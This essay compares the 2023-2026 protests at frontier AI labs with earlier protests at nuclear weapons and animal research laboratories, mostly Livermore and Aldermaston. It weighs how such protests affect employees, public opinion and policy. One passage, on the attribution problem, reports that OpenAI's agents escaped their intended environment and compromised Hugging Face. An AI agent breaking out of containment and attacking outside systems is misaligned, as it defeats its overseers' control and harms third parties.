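# Protests at nuclear weapons and animal research laboratories as precedents for protests at AI labs

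## What is being compared, and how can the effect of a laboratory protest be judged?

A laboratory protest targets a place of research, or the researchers who work there, and not only a government or parliament. Since 2023 demonstrators have held such protests at frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many of the demonstrators believe that AI systems could escape human control and kill a great many people, perhaps everyone, and they want the companies to stop or slow down. In two earlier movements, opponents of nuclear weapons protested at the institutions that design them, and opponents of animal experiments protested at the universities and companies that perform them. Those campaigns went on for decades, long enough for their effects to show. The AI protests are less than four years old, and the main sources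 on them are still news reports and the organisers' own posts.

### AI lab protests from 2023 to December 2026

The early protests were small pickets outside company offices. PauseAI organised many of them, according to *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* in the AI newsletter Transformer. PauseAI is a network of local groups founded in 2023 by the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma, and it wants a temporary halt to training the most powerful general AI systems. Holly Elmore, who leads its US branch, has attributed the low turnout to temperament. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes her as saying that people who truly understand the issue "tend to not like protesting".

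PauseAI requires its members to stay within the law, and says this is why a rival group, Stop AI, was founded in 2024. Stop AI's founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, wanted to practise civil disobedience, which means openly breaking a law without violence, and accepting arrest, to make a political point. In February 2025 police arrested Reichstadter and two other members who had blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. That November, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat from a senior Stop AI member, and both groups condemned violence.

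On 1 September 2025 Reichstadter began a hunger strike near the entrance to Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. Morgan (2026) describes a chalkboard beside his chair that read "Stop the Race to General Intelligence!" The SF Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) reported that three men fasted outside AI companies that month. Reichstadter asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to stop developing frontier AI, and ended his fast after 30 days. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's London headquarters. He made a smaller request, that its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, say publicly that DeepMind would stop if every other major lab in the world also stopped. Trazzi told the magazine Dazed that he had looked for something Hassabis "might actually do, or agree to, in the next couple of weeks".

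A new group, Stop the AI Race, demanded this conditional pause at marches in San Francisco in 2026. On 21 March its marchers went from Anthropic to OpenAI and then to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) put the crowd at Anthropic in the dozens. Hunter (2026), in *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*, photographed hundreds of people at a larger march on 11 July, which went from OpenAI to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Trazzi, one of the organisers, had expected about 200 people from 13 groups, and relayed an estimate that half of them came from AI safety circles and half from groups of the kind that oppose data centres. The writer Robin Sloan joined because the demand was precise and the companies could conceivably meet it (Sloan, 2026, *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*).

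By autumn some organisers were also addressing politicians. In September Trazzi announced a march past OpenAI and Anthropic to City Hall, to ask San Francisco's mayor and supervisors to declare an "AI Emergency" and halt frontier development in the city. About two dozen people came to a Stop the AI Race rally on 17 September outside Dreamforce, a large technology conference, according to *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026). Another two dozen or so stood outside OpenAI on 20 October for "Freeze AI Now", a walkout with rallies in 50 US cities and on college campuses. Its organiser was Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unionists had launched in August. The protesters wanted a freeze on AI development so that Congress could write rules, according to *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI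 Headquarters* (KQED, 2026).

On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people demonstrated at its headquarters. Police arrested four of them, again including Reichstadter, for blocking the front doors of the lobby, as Pho (2026) reported in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) reports that some of the crowd wanted AI companies to ban recursive self-improvement, in which an AI could design and build its own successor. Protesters at the Nasdaq building in New York, where police made at least four more arrests, mainly objected instead that the offering put ordinary people's pension savings at risk, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic’s IPO*.

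Four days later Elliot Callender, aged 22, began a hunger strike outside the same San Francisco headquarters. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) lists eight conditions, any one of which would end it. The easiest is for Anthropic to put a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products. A harder one is for the company to halt all AI development and spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. The strike was in its tenth day on 2 December (Pho, *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, 2026).

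### The two precedents

A weapons laboratory designs nuclear weapons. The best known in the United States are Los Alamos in New Mexico, which built the first atomic bombs, and Livermore in California, which opened in 1952. Britain's is at Aldermaston, west of London. During the Cold War, their scientists worked out the physics of new warheads and tested the designs in nuclear explosions. Pacifists, church groups, students and some scientists objected to the danger of nuclear war and to making such weapons at all. British campaigners first marched from London to Aldermaston at Easter 1958. Protests at the American laboratories peaked in the early 1980s with mass blockades of the gates at Livermore, where smaller vigils have continued since.

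Animal research laboratories use live animals to study disease and behaviour, and to test whether drugs and chemicals are safe. Some belong to universities and others to companies, such as Huntingdon Life Sciences in Britain, which tested products for other firms and which activists tried to close from 1999. British opposition to such experiments goes back to the nineteenth century, but the movement considered here grew in Britain and the United States from the 1970s. It included welfare societies that wanted less suffering and abolitionists who wanted no animal experiments. Most members campaigned lawfully. A small minority broke into laboratories, destroyed equipment or threatened researchers, but the worst of this had faded by the 2010s.

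### Why protest at a workplace?

People who want a new law normally go to a parliament. Climate activists in several countries have gone on hunger strike to press governments, as Transformer points out, whereas the AI hunger strikers of 2025 went to the companies. One plausible reason is that supporters of AI regulation had just seen the Trump administration rescind the order on AI that President Biden issued in October 2023. A company can also stop training a model without waiting for a vote. But a company that stops alone may fall behind, and PauseAI's *Theory of Change* gives these "race dynamics" as a main reason why no pause has happened yet. The conditional pause is meant to address this problem, since each chief executive would promise to stop only if the others did.

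People who protest at a workplace may hope to persuade the staff. Few people have the skills to build a frontier model or a warhead, so a handful of employees who resign or refuse an assignment could matter more than a large crowd outside. Trazzi's September announcement invited employees of AI companies to join the march. If persuasion is the aim, the protest should be judged by what employees think and do afterwards rather than by turnout.

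Another aim is to make the work more expensive. Protesters can block doors, force a laboratory to pay for guards, or scare off the firms it depends on. Trazzi had come to think a one-day protest was useless for this. Companies feel pressure when protesters come every day and are "actually being annoying", he told Transformer. This kind of protest can be judged by how close the cost it imposes comes to what the laboratory would lose by giving in. Four people in a lobby doorway, on the day of the largest share offering on record, plainly did not come close. The campaign against Huntingdon, which targeted the company's financiers and suppliers, came much closer.

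Protesting outside a famous company can also attract press coverage. The people outside OpenAI on 20 October wanted something from Congress that OpenAI could not have granted, but the location helped show viewers what the complaint was about. Even very small protests can get coverage this way. At least three technology publications reported on Callender's fast on 27 November, though only one or two people took part. In this sense, a protest succeeds if people who were not there hear about the issue and some of them change their minds, even if the company's employees do not.

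A protest can also work through shame, to which an institution is most exposed when it claims high standards. Anthropic has built much of its reputation on warnings about AI, and Pho describes the November demonstrators as reminding the public that the company had invoked the end of the world while growing rich. *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (Ferreira, 2026) quotes Callender, who was also counting on embarrassment: "It would be bad press for Anthropic if I had to go 40+ days". The evidence to look for is a change in conduct that the institution makes to protect its reputation. A sympathetic statement is its easiest response, so it should not count for much on its own.

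These aims can conflict. A protest that keeps employees out of the building may put arrests on the evening news but leave those employees angry with the protesters and no more doubtful about their work. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a protest "worked" without saying which aim is meant.

### Three outcomes and the evidence for them

The comparison turns on three outcomes: what protests did to employees, to public opinion and to research policy.

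The best evidence of a protest's effect on employees is what they said and did at the time, and the reasons they gave: resignation letters, refusals, petitions, and interviews with people who stayed. Recruitment figures also help. Fear and resentment count as effects as much as doubt does. Such evidence is easy to misread, as the AI cases already show. KQED reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, was among the demonstrators on 19 November. His presence shows sympathy between a former insider and the protesters, but he had already resigned, so this protest cannot have caused his resignation, though an earlier one might have contributed. By 30 July, less than three weeks after the July march, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework that could slow AI development. However, Axios'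 *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) credits the summer's leaps in AI capability, and the march fell on a Saturday, when most of the staff were presumably at home.

To measure a protest's effect on public opinion, researchers need polls that ask the same question before and after it, or experiments that show some people a report of a protest, show others something else, and compare their answers. They also need to distinguish awareness of the issue, agreement with the protesters' cause, and approval of the protesters themselves, because one can rise while another falls. A trend in opinion alone is weak evidence that protests had an effect. In Britain, the share of people who said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62% to 72% between two Ada Lovelace Institute surveys, the first in 2023. Small pickets took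 place during that period, but there was also a great deal of other news about AI that could have changed people's views.

Research policy covers decisions about which research may go ahead, with what money and under what rules. These decisions can be made by a laboratory's managers, a university, a funder or a legislature. Evidence that a protest affected them can be found in rules, budgets and licences, and in what laboratories do once the rules exist. Statements of intent are much weaker evidence. The Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, has written that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers did the same and there were a way to verify that they had stopped. Sloan took that sentence to express the marchers' demand. Trazzi objected that a chief executive who "expects" to do something has not committed to it, which seems right. In June 2026,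 when Anthropic published a call for public deliberation on recursive self-improvement, Fortune (2026) observed that the company's revised safety policy left it "significantly less constrained" by its own rules than before.

### The attribution problem

A policy change that follows a protest may owe nothing to it. The marchers of July 2026 wanted the labs to agree to a pause, and by early September OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier-model development. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) traces that decision to an accident in which OpenAI's own agents got out of their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI would very probably have paused without the march. It also paused on its own, whereas the marchers had asked for an agreement among the labs.

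Organisers have an interest in crediting a protest with whatever follows it. Some months after Trazzi's fast, Hassabis said he would be open to a conditional pause, and Stop The AI Race (2026) cited this in its invitation to the March protest as evidence that "Public pressure works". The fast may have prompted him, but the same invitation quotes Amodei as saying at Davos that he would agree to a pause with Hassabis if coordination were possible. Amodei had not yet faced a march with that demand, and Reichstadter, outside his office, had asked for something much stronger. Because Amodei said nearly the same thing without having faced that request, the request explains less of Hassabis's statement than it first seemed to.

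Comparisons of this kind are one way to narrow the problem. Another is to look for records from the time in which decision-makers mention the protest, preferably decision-makers with no wish to flatter the protesters. It also helps to check whether the change began before the protest, and whether it matches what the protesters wanted closely enough to suggest a link. These checks matter even more for the nuclear and animal campaigns, which lasted decades, because wars, scandals and elections repeatedly occurred between the protests and the policy decisions.

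Protesters can also underestimate their own effect. The British group Insulate Britain blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the tactic, and the group itself said its direct action had not achieved its goals. But Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, credits the blockades with greatly raising the profile of insulation and says more moderate groups then won real policy changes, Transformer reports. That would be a positive radical flank effect, in which a movement's most extreme part increases support for its moderate part. This causal claim needs the same checks as any other, because the blockades took place in autumn 2021, when British energy bills had begun to rise steeply and gave politicians another reason to talk about insulation.

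## What happened at the gates of Livermore and other weapons laboratories?

The Livermore blockaders learned much of what they knew about blocking a gate from the campaign against nuclear power. In the later 1970s the Clamshell Alliance in New England, and after it the Abalone Alliance in California, brought crowds to reactor sites to risk arrest together. Barbara Epstein, a historian who joined this movement, describes in *Political Protest and Cultural Revolution* (1991) how people formed small groups, made decisions by consensus and practised civil disobedience in large numbers. In 1981 the Abalone Alliance blockaded the unfinished Diablo Canyon power plant on the Californian coast. The plant's owner, a utility, had publicly predicted 40,000 to 60,000 blockaders. According to FoundSF's *The Diablo Canyon Blockade 1981*, the county sheriff cited that wild estimate when asking the governor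 for 500 National Guard troops, and got them.

Another group of activists, the UC Nuclear Weapons Labs Conversion Project, already wanted Livermore and Los Alamos to switch to peaceful research. The University of California ran both laboratories for the federal government. The group's members explained their choice of target in Science for the People's *Challenging the Weapons Labs*. A laboratory gave its neighbours a connection to the nuclear arms business, which most people thought of as "out of sight and far away". The university also had regents and administrators whom campaigners could confront in person.

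In October 1981, veterans of the Diablo Canyon protests, members of the Conversion Project and many newcomers to the cause founded the Livermore Action Group in Berkeley. According to *Protestors block gates of weapons lab* (Raymond, 1982), the group wanted to present criticism of the arms race to the laboratory's employees, win a freeze on the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons, and convert the laboratory to useful civilian work. A freeze was up to Washington and Moscow, so from the start the group was addressing the government and the public as well as the laboratory's staff.

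### Five blockades in five months

The first blockade began before 7 a.m. on 1 February 1982. Demonstrators walked up to the laboratory's four gates in waves and sat down in the road while about 700 supporters watched. Officers arrested 170 of the demonstrators, and the blockade was over by ten. Those arrested included a San Francisco sheriff's deputy and a 17-year-old employee of the laboratory. The Christian Science Monitor's *Ellsberg, others arrested in protest at A-arms lab* reported that Daniel Ellsberg, the former defence analyst who had leaked the Pentagon Papers, was also arrested. By Raymond's account, this was the largest act of civil disobedience in the San Francisco Bay Area for more than ten years.

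Smaller groups came back in the spring. On 1 March, a man and a handful of others blocked the south gate. He recalls in Waging Nonviolence's *Livermore, thirty years on* (2012) that most of them got a week in the county jail. On 10 May, just after Mother's Day, police arrested 66 women and two men.

The fifth blockade, on 21 June, was far bigger. A week earlier, police in Manhattan had arrested 1,600 people who were trying to block the United Nations missions of the nuclear powers, so the Livermore organisers were drawing on a national surge in protest. Stallone (1982), in *Blockading the Bombmakers*, describes how the blockaders prolonged the arrests. Each time police arrested one line and led it away, a new line formed just down the road. Officers then had to announce the offence again, pose for an arrest photograph, handcuff each person and lead them off. "Minglers", who did not intend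 to be arrested, stood in each line to thicken it and slipped away as the police moved in. By 1.30 p.m. police had arrested 1,332 of about 4,000 protesters, and they arrested another 89 the next day. Ets-Hokin (2022), in *Finding aid to the Livermore Action Group records*, instead gives 1,360 arrests and 7,000 demonstrators over two days.

Jack Kahn, an associate director of the laboratory, put that Monday's security cost at $500,000 to $1 million. Officers had come from the highway patrol, the county, the university, the city of Oakland, the National Guard and the regional parks. Stallone pointed out that the laboratory spent about as much on nuclear weapons development every working day. He meant to show how large the bill was, but with about 250 working days in a year, one blockade of this size would have added only about 0.4% to the annual cost of the weapons work. Cars full of employees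 came to a stop that morning, but the blockade did not close the laboratory. To matter financially, the group would have needed to bring out thousands of people week after week.

### Affinity groups, consensus and nonviolence

The basic unit of the protests was the affinity group, a small circle of people who went to the gate together and looked after one another in jail. Members of some groups shared a church or a feminist outlook, while others were neighbours, parents or friends. Each group chose a "spoke" to represent it on a spokes council, which made the main decisions about an action. Work groups of five to 20 people took on particular tasks, and a small, partly paid office staff supported them all. The members decided by consensus, not majority vote. Spokes took a proposal back to their groups, returned with any concerns, and repeated this until the members had dealt with everyone's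 reservations.

Organisers expected every blockader to take a six-hour training session first. George Franklin Hawkins, one of the group's staff, later described such a session in *Direct Action*, a historical novel published under the name Luke Hauser. His characters rehearse talking with laboratory workers, reaching a decision under pressure and getting arrested. The book is fiction, but Hawkins used the group's archive to write it, and it gives a believable reason why large blockades grew out of small ones. The narrator's main fear about civil disobedience is being alone in jail, and he loses much of that fear when he hears that 170 people went to jail together in February.

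Members disagreed about what nonviolence required. In letters to It's About Times (1982), the Abalone Alliance's newspaper, one blockader complained that others had called people "violent" for chanting or for questioning the guards' authority. Another wrote that the nonviolence code left no place for anger, rage or love. The group's mixed aims made this argument hard to avoid. Someone who hoped to start a conversation with a physicist had good reason to be polite to him, even while sitting in front of his car. Someone who had come to stop the work had less. (Kahn, for his part, told The Christian Science Monitor in June 1982 that employees and protesters had similar goals but disagreed about how to reach them.)

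### Jail solidarity

The blockaders' most effective tactic was refusing to cooperate with the court after their arrest. A court can deal with a crowd quickly if most defendants pay a fine, post bail or accept probation. In February 1982 almost all of those arrested refused all three, demanded the same treatment for first-time and repeat offenders, and threatened to ask for jury trials. The county faced the cost of jailing and then trying them. The judge let a group of 158 prisoners choose between paying $210, staying in jail for another five days and doing seven days of community service, with no probation for anyone. Most chose community service, and some planned to do theirs in Livermore so that they could talk to the residents.

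In June 1982 the authorities conceded faster. They reduced the charges to jaywalking, which spared the county the expense of jury trials, and released everyone by midnight on Wednesday with sentences of time served.

The group returned the following summer, on 20 June 1983, as part of an International Day of Nuclear Disarmament, for which it had sponsored protests elsewhere too. Stallone's *LAG blockades Livermore Lab, sits in at jail* (1983) reports that between 2,500 and 4,000 people took part, facing about 1,000 officers, and that police arrested 980 adults and 72 juveniles. Police closed the road to one of the four gates, which left the blockaders three to cover, and took about four hours to clear a way for traffic. Joe Hurley, a deputy district attorney who had lost patience by then, asked for two years' probation, plus 11 days in jail or a $250 fine. Breaking probation could mean up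 to six months in jail, which would have given anyone who accepted it a strong reason not to block a road again.

The prisoners refused to leave for their court hearings. The county was holding them in rented circus tents on the grounds of Santa Rita jail, because the group had won a court ruling that barred the county from using Camp Parks, the former army base where it had held the women in 1982. The base had been the site of radiation experiments. *Blockaders held at rad test site* (1982) describes women weeping when they found out, although state tests of the base's water detected no radiation. The group's lawyers tried to remove the judge, John Lewis, for bias, saying he belonged to a private club that laboratory employees had organised to improve relations with the town. Lewis would not step down or negotiate, and he threatened 45-day sentences for anyone who pleaded not guilty in order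 to get out and then lost at trial.

The tents alone cost the county $20,000 a day, and after more than a week Hurley dropped the demand for probation. The judges insisted on eight days in jail or a $240 fine, and the prisoners agreed. Stallone edited the Abalone Alliance's newspaper, so his account of a victory by the prisoners deserves some caution, but the sums involved make it believable, and the probation demand was dropped. The blockaders of 1982 had gone home within three days, while those of 1983 who stayed in the tents until the hearings on 1 July spent at least 11 days in custody. Those who then chose jail over the fine got out on 4 July.

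Two weeks in a tent could turn someone with little knowledge of the issue into an activist. One writer recalls in Waging Nonviolence that a young man told the judge at 3 a.m. he had joined the blockade "as a lark" and had known almost nothing about the issue. After a fortnight of workshops led by Ellsberg and others, he said, "thanks to you, judge, now I'm an anti-nuclear activist!" But few people with a job or small children could have spent two weeks there.

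### The argument of autumn 1983

Members of the Livermore Action Group were the first to say something was wrong. That summer, *It's About Times* asked in an editorial whether it was worth putting so much preparation and jail time into an event whose impact depended on news coverage, and whether civil disobedience was "a luxury that only a few can afford". In August, some members brought a "Campaign Proposal" to the group's annual congress, which argued about it for a full day and postponed a decision. A month later, after another long day, a regional council adopted an amended version.

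In *Livermore Action Group Adopts New Strategy, Fall 1983*, Haber (1983) argues for the change by listing the group's failings. She had helped draft the proposal, so the account is an advocate's, but it is unusually frank. The June blockade had drawn 20% fewer participants than the year before, and arrests fell by almost the same proportion, from 1,332 to 1,052. The group had a network of more than 2,000 activists in 200 affinity groups, yet 30 or 40 people did most of the organising, and the others resented them for it. Members were still overwhelmingly white and mostly middle class. Haber blamed much of this on the total emphasis on civil disobedience, which kept out people who could not risk arrest, made heroes of those who could do the most of it, and taught people little about running an organisation.

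She proposed that the group choose a goal for the next several months to a year and then use whatever tactics suited it, including legal demonstrations, education, community organising and coalitions, as well as blockades. The group had done some of this before. At its August 1982 conference, it had planned a funeral march for the laboratory's thirtieth anniversary, with mourners in black outside the open house. Under the new plan, such events would be part of a strategy, and affinity groups would share the work of organising them.

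Opponents feared that the group would lose its commitment to civil disobedience, which set it apart from other peace groups. Haber conceded that this might happen for a while, but expected that a larger number of trained organisers would eventually mount more blockades. She thought opponents had a deeper fear of losing the community itself. Sharing danger and taking feelings seriously had held together people who disagreed about a lot, and an open fight over strategy might split them. Haber answered that avoiding the fight was already causing people who wanted change to drift away, and could leave a group existing mainly for the sake of its members' experience of it.

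Epstein's account helps explain why this fear was so strong. She had gone to jail with about a thousand others for blocking the road at Livermore. She argues that outsiders cannot properly understand the movement, because its members wanted to turn political protest into cultural revolution. If living by consensus in an affinity group is already part of the new society, a proposal to spend less time on blockades and more on leaflets would change more than tactics. This view also means that some members could count a blockade as a success even if it had no effect on the laboratory.

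Haber's diagnosis is plausible, but the fall in numbers does not prove it. More than 60 disarmament actions took place on the same day in June 1983, ten of them abroad, and some people who had come to Livermore in 1982 may have joined one nearer home. A second blockade is also less novel than a first. Lawful protest did not obviously draw more people, either. A legal demonstration at the laboratory on 25 June, while the prisoners were still in their tents, drew 3,500 people, about as many as had joined the blockade and its supporting marches. Haber's remedies also partly conflicted. She wanted a broader membership, but she also wanted the group to speak more openly about its anti-imperialist politics. One blockader of 1982, a bookseller, had told The Christian Science Monitor that even her stockbroker supported her and thought he might join her some day, but more openly anti-imperialist politics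 would probably have put him off.

Even after changing its strategy, the group held no blockade at Livermore in 1984, because members feared it would be smaller than the earlier ones, according to Ets-Hokin. Individual affinity groups still blocked the road that year, but the organisation dissolved in 1985. The Waging Nonviolence article credits it with contributing to later movements, including the one against corporate globalisation. Mass arrests continued at other nuclear sites. On one Sunday in August 1987, police arrested 320 people at the Rocky Flats weapons plant in Colorado and 228 in Nevada, where the government tested its bombs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *548 Seized in Nuclear Weapons Protests* (1987).

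### Marching to Aldermaston

British campaigners had started with the kind of protest that Haber wanted more of. The first Aldermaston march, at Easter 1958, took four days to cover the roughly 50 miles from Trafalgar Square in London to the laboratory. A small pacifist group, the Direct Action Committee Against Nuclear War, planned it with the support of the new Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND). Several thousand people walked at least part of the way. The next year CND took charge and reversed the route, so that the march finished with a rally in London. By the early 1960s the rally was drawing tens of thousands.

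Joining a march is much easier than joining a blockade. Families could join for an afternoon, nobody had to risk a criminal record, and a Labour Party member or a vicar could take part without embarrassment. But the Aldermaston march put almost no pressure on the laboratory. The marchers came over a holiday weekend, when most of the staff were presumably at home, and they did not try to stop anyone from working. Aldermaston gave the campaign a name and a place that people could picture, but the marchers' demand was for the British government to give up the bomb. CND later reversed the route to fit that demand, so the crowd walked away from the laboratory and towards Parliament. The Livermore blockaders had to come on a working morning because they wanted to block the employees' cars.

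The British movement then had the Livermore argument in reverse, as some campaigners decided that lawful marches were too easy to ignore. In 1960 the philosopher Bertrand Russell resigned as CND's president to lead the Committee of 100, which organised mass sit-downs. The Easter crowds still shrank after 1963. The broad, lawful protest had lasted a year or two longer than the Livermore Action Group later would before it also declined.

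### The vigils since

Protesters have kept returning to Livermore, mainly on Good Friday and on 6 August, the anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. Church groups organise the Good Friday event, which begins with a service and ends with some of the worshippers blocking a gate. One year it drew about 500 people and police arrested 40 of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *40 Protesters Arrested*. *Livermore lab security arrests 40 in annual Good Friday anti-nuke protest* (Thomas, 2014) reported that about 115 people came in 2014 and that security officers again arrested 40, including a Dominican nun. NBC Bay Area described those arrested in 2014 as "aging and graying".

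The authorities now respond mildly to the protesters. In 2014 officers cited people for obstructing a public road and released them, and a laboratory spokesman praised the way the officers had handled the protest, according to NBC Bay Area. After one Hiroshima Day protest, at which 30 people blocked an entrance, The Nuclear Resister did not expect prosecutors to pursue anyone. Jail solidarity works only if the state wants to hold or punish people. Some police understood this as early as July 1983, when blockaders sat down outside a naval weapons station in nearby Concord. The Navy bused its workers in an hour early, and that evening the police released the people they had arrested, without charging them, to limit cost and publicity.

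On 6 August 2025, about 100 people gathered at Livermore's west gate for the eightieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. Kelley and Yundt (2025), in *Nine people block entrance to Livermore Lab*, describe a "die-in", in which some participants lay in the road while others traced their bodies. Nine people then blocked the gate, and police cited and released them. The organisers included Tri-Valley CAREs, a local watchdog group that also uses methods other than protest. A year later, Daniel Ellsberg's widow, Patricia, spoke at the same gate. Activists joined hands across the road and blocked it for about 30 minutes, according to Tri-Valley CAREs' *Activists gather at Livermore Lab to demand nuclear abolition* (2026). Thirteen of them were cited and released.

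## How did weapons scientists interpret the protests?

Much of the evidence about how Livermore's staff saw their opponents comes from Hugh Gusterson, who campaigned for a nuclear freeze in San Francisco before he studied anthropology at Stanford. The campaign once sent him to a high school to debate Tom Ramos, a Livermore weapons designer. *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists* (Dreifus, 2002) reports that Gusterson was shocked to find he really liked Ramos. According to MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture*, Gusterson gave up his plan to do fieldwork in Africa and moved to the town of Livermore in 1987. He spent about two years there, and wrote a Stanford dissertation, *Testing times*, and then a book, *Nuclear Rites* (1996).

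### An anthropologist in Livermore

Gusterson's first contact was a weapons designer who had escaped from North Korea as a young man and whose child was a Stanford undergraduate. Gusterson only meant to ask him whether a study was feasible, but the designer asked if he had brought a notebook and then talked about his life for three hours. Gusterson then asked each person he interviewed to suggest others. He shared houses with laboratory employees, ate in the cafeteria, played on the laboratory's basketball and baseball teams, and tried different churches on Sundays. He told people who he was and what he was studying.

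Secrecy kept Gusterson from learning about the scientists' work by joining in, as anthropologists often do. *Nuclear Rites*, a review by Yee (1998), points out that his book therefore rests on interviews. The book ends with fourteen pages of responses from nine of his subjects, including laboratory workers, local church leaders and activists. Earlier, a hydrogen-bomb designer had come to one of Gusterson's talks in a loincloth, carrying a goat's head with a rattle inside it, and shaken it every time Gusterson made a point. Gusterson took this as satire on being studied like a primitive tribe.

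The interviews are good evidence of how people who had stayed at Livermore explained their work to a friendly outsider, but much weaker evidence of how many people had changed their minds. Referrals led Gusterson from one willing talker to the next, and employees with private doubts had reasons to hide them from a stranger who shared a house with their colleagues. He also arrived four years after the last mass blockade, and some of the people most troubled by the protests may have left by then.

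### Churchgoers and former protesters

Gusterson expected the weapons scientists to be Reagan Republicans, but some were Democrats. Some had been active in the civil rights movement or had protested against the Vietnam War. In a 2008 interview with the physician and anti-nuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott, he said that about three-quarters of the people he interviewed were active Christians of some kind. Most belonged to moderate denominations, such as the Catholic, Methodist, Episcopalian and Lutheran churches. He met only a few evangelicals, some of whom thought their work was part of God's plan to end the world in fire, and he found them the most troubling to get to know.

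One designer had protested against the Vietnam War as a graduate student and then finished his degree when jobs for physicists were scarce. He reasoned that conventional weapons he designed would actually kill people, while nuclear weapons would save lives by strengthening deterrence. Other designers wanted to resist communism, or liked the equipment. Donald King, an administrator who later quit and joined the anti-nuclear movement, believed most people took the job because they needed work and the pay was good, and had never thought much about whether it was moral. The Los Alamos Study Group, a watchdog organisation, reproduces his explanation from Gusterson's book.

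Protesters who thought the laboratory was full of warmongers were wrong about many of the employees driving past them. Some of those employees had once said the same things as the protesters at other demonstrations.

### How the laboratory absorbed criticism

Gusterson describes how newcomers gradually became weapons scientists, starting with the security clearance. Investigators looked into a new employee's life before the laboratory let him see secret work. In a passage reproduced in the Los Alamos Study Group's *Working with Secrets*, Gusterson argues that clearance and the daily practice of secrecy made the scientists a privileged but rather isolated elite, loyal to one another and inclined to watch their own behaviour. Some avoided anything that might look suspect, such as a meeting of peace activists. Designers could not discuss their work at home and could talk freely about it only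 with each other. MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997) reports that one wife first found out about her husband's project by sitting in on his interview with Gusterson.

Secrecy also made it harder to leave. Debra Rosenthal interviewed scientists at Los Alamos and at Sandia, which designs the non-nuclear parts of warheads, and found that they could not list classified projects on a public résumé. One told her, "The longer you stay in weapons work, the harder it is to leave." After ten years, a scientist would have had little to show another employer, which gave him a practical reason not to start agreeing with the protesters.

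Nuclear tests, which the United States carried out until 1992, did the most to bind the weapons scientists together. Designers competed to have their ideas tested, and a young scientist remained an apprentice until he got a test of his own. An elite designer might prepare for 18 months, working 70 or 80 hours a week towards the end, and some slept on cots in their offices. If the bomb exploded with the force he had predicted, he had proved himself to his colleagues. Gusterson calls the tests rites of passage. He thinks they also taught the scientists to feel that people control the bombs, and that this confidence spread to the whole system of deterrence, of which each test was a "symbolic simulation". If he is right, the designers were drawing a larger conclusion than the tests could support, because exploding a bomb in Nevada can't show how a frightened government will behave.

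The designers justified their work morally by their belief that deterrence works. They were quite sure that nobody would ever use the weapons, and one told Gusterson that he could never work on conventional arms because that would be immoral. The kind of protest most common at Livermore is unlikely to change this belief. When a demonstrator describes what a warhead would do to a city, the designer hears a reason why no one will dare to fire it. To persuade him, the demonstrator would have to argue that deterrence might fail, which is harder to express in a slogan.

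Finally, the scientists enjoyed the work. One called Livermore "the ultimate toy shop", and its staff did not have to write grant proposals or face tenure committees, as they would have at a university. They talked about physics far more than politics. Most of those Gusterson interviewed mentioned what their bombs might do to people only in passing. Their usual vocabulary helped them avoid the subject, since they called what they tested a "device", never a bomb, and described its victims as "carbonized".

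Gusterson compares three scientists who had watched nuclear explosions above ground. The first called the blast "a very spectacular result". The second felt a heaviness that left him with lasting misgivings about his work. The third crouched in terror and wet himself. The experience changed his mind, and he eventually stopped working on weapons. By the 1980s the tests took place underground, so designers no longer experienced the blasts directly and saw only needles flickering on their instruments in the control room.

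Gusterson arrived with bad dreams about nuclear war and noticed that they stopped over time as he absorbed the scientists' ease with the bomb. He does not say that anyone persuaded him by argument. His experience suggests that being among the scientists made him less afraid, but the Cold War was ending in the same years, which probably also reassured many people who had never met a weapons scientist.

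### What they thought of the crowds at the gate

Paul Brown, a Livermore weapons scientist who had to drive through the demonstrations, wrote in *Ethics and Nuclear Weapons Research* (1989) that his thoughts became focused each time he passed the barriers. He believed that the demonstrators made him and his colleagues consider the ethics more thoroughly, and that the result "reinforces personal convictions of what our job is all about". He therefore thought the demonstrations were a good thing.

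Brown also found reasons to discount the protests. He argued that voters had chosen a strong defence and that the demonstrators were a small and shrinking minority. More than 1,200 people were arrested at one protest in 1982, but by 1989 he rarely saw even 100 at the gate. The assumption that the designers were suffering from a "disease of nuclearism", a phrase he took from the political scientist Joseph Nye, bothered him most. Brown thought that people who explained his views as a sickness had excused themselves from answering them.

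Brown also claimed that weapons scientists thought about policy much more than the general public did. That may be true, but most of those Gusterson met were unaware of Article 6 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits the nuclear powers to negotiate an end to the arms race. One designer told him that no such commitment existed. Gusterson was so angry that he posted the designer a photocopy of the treaty.

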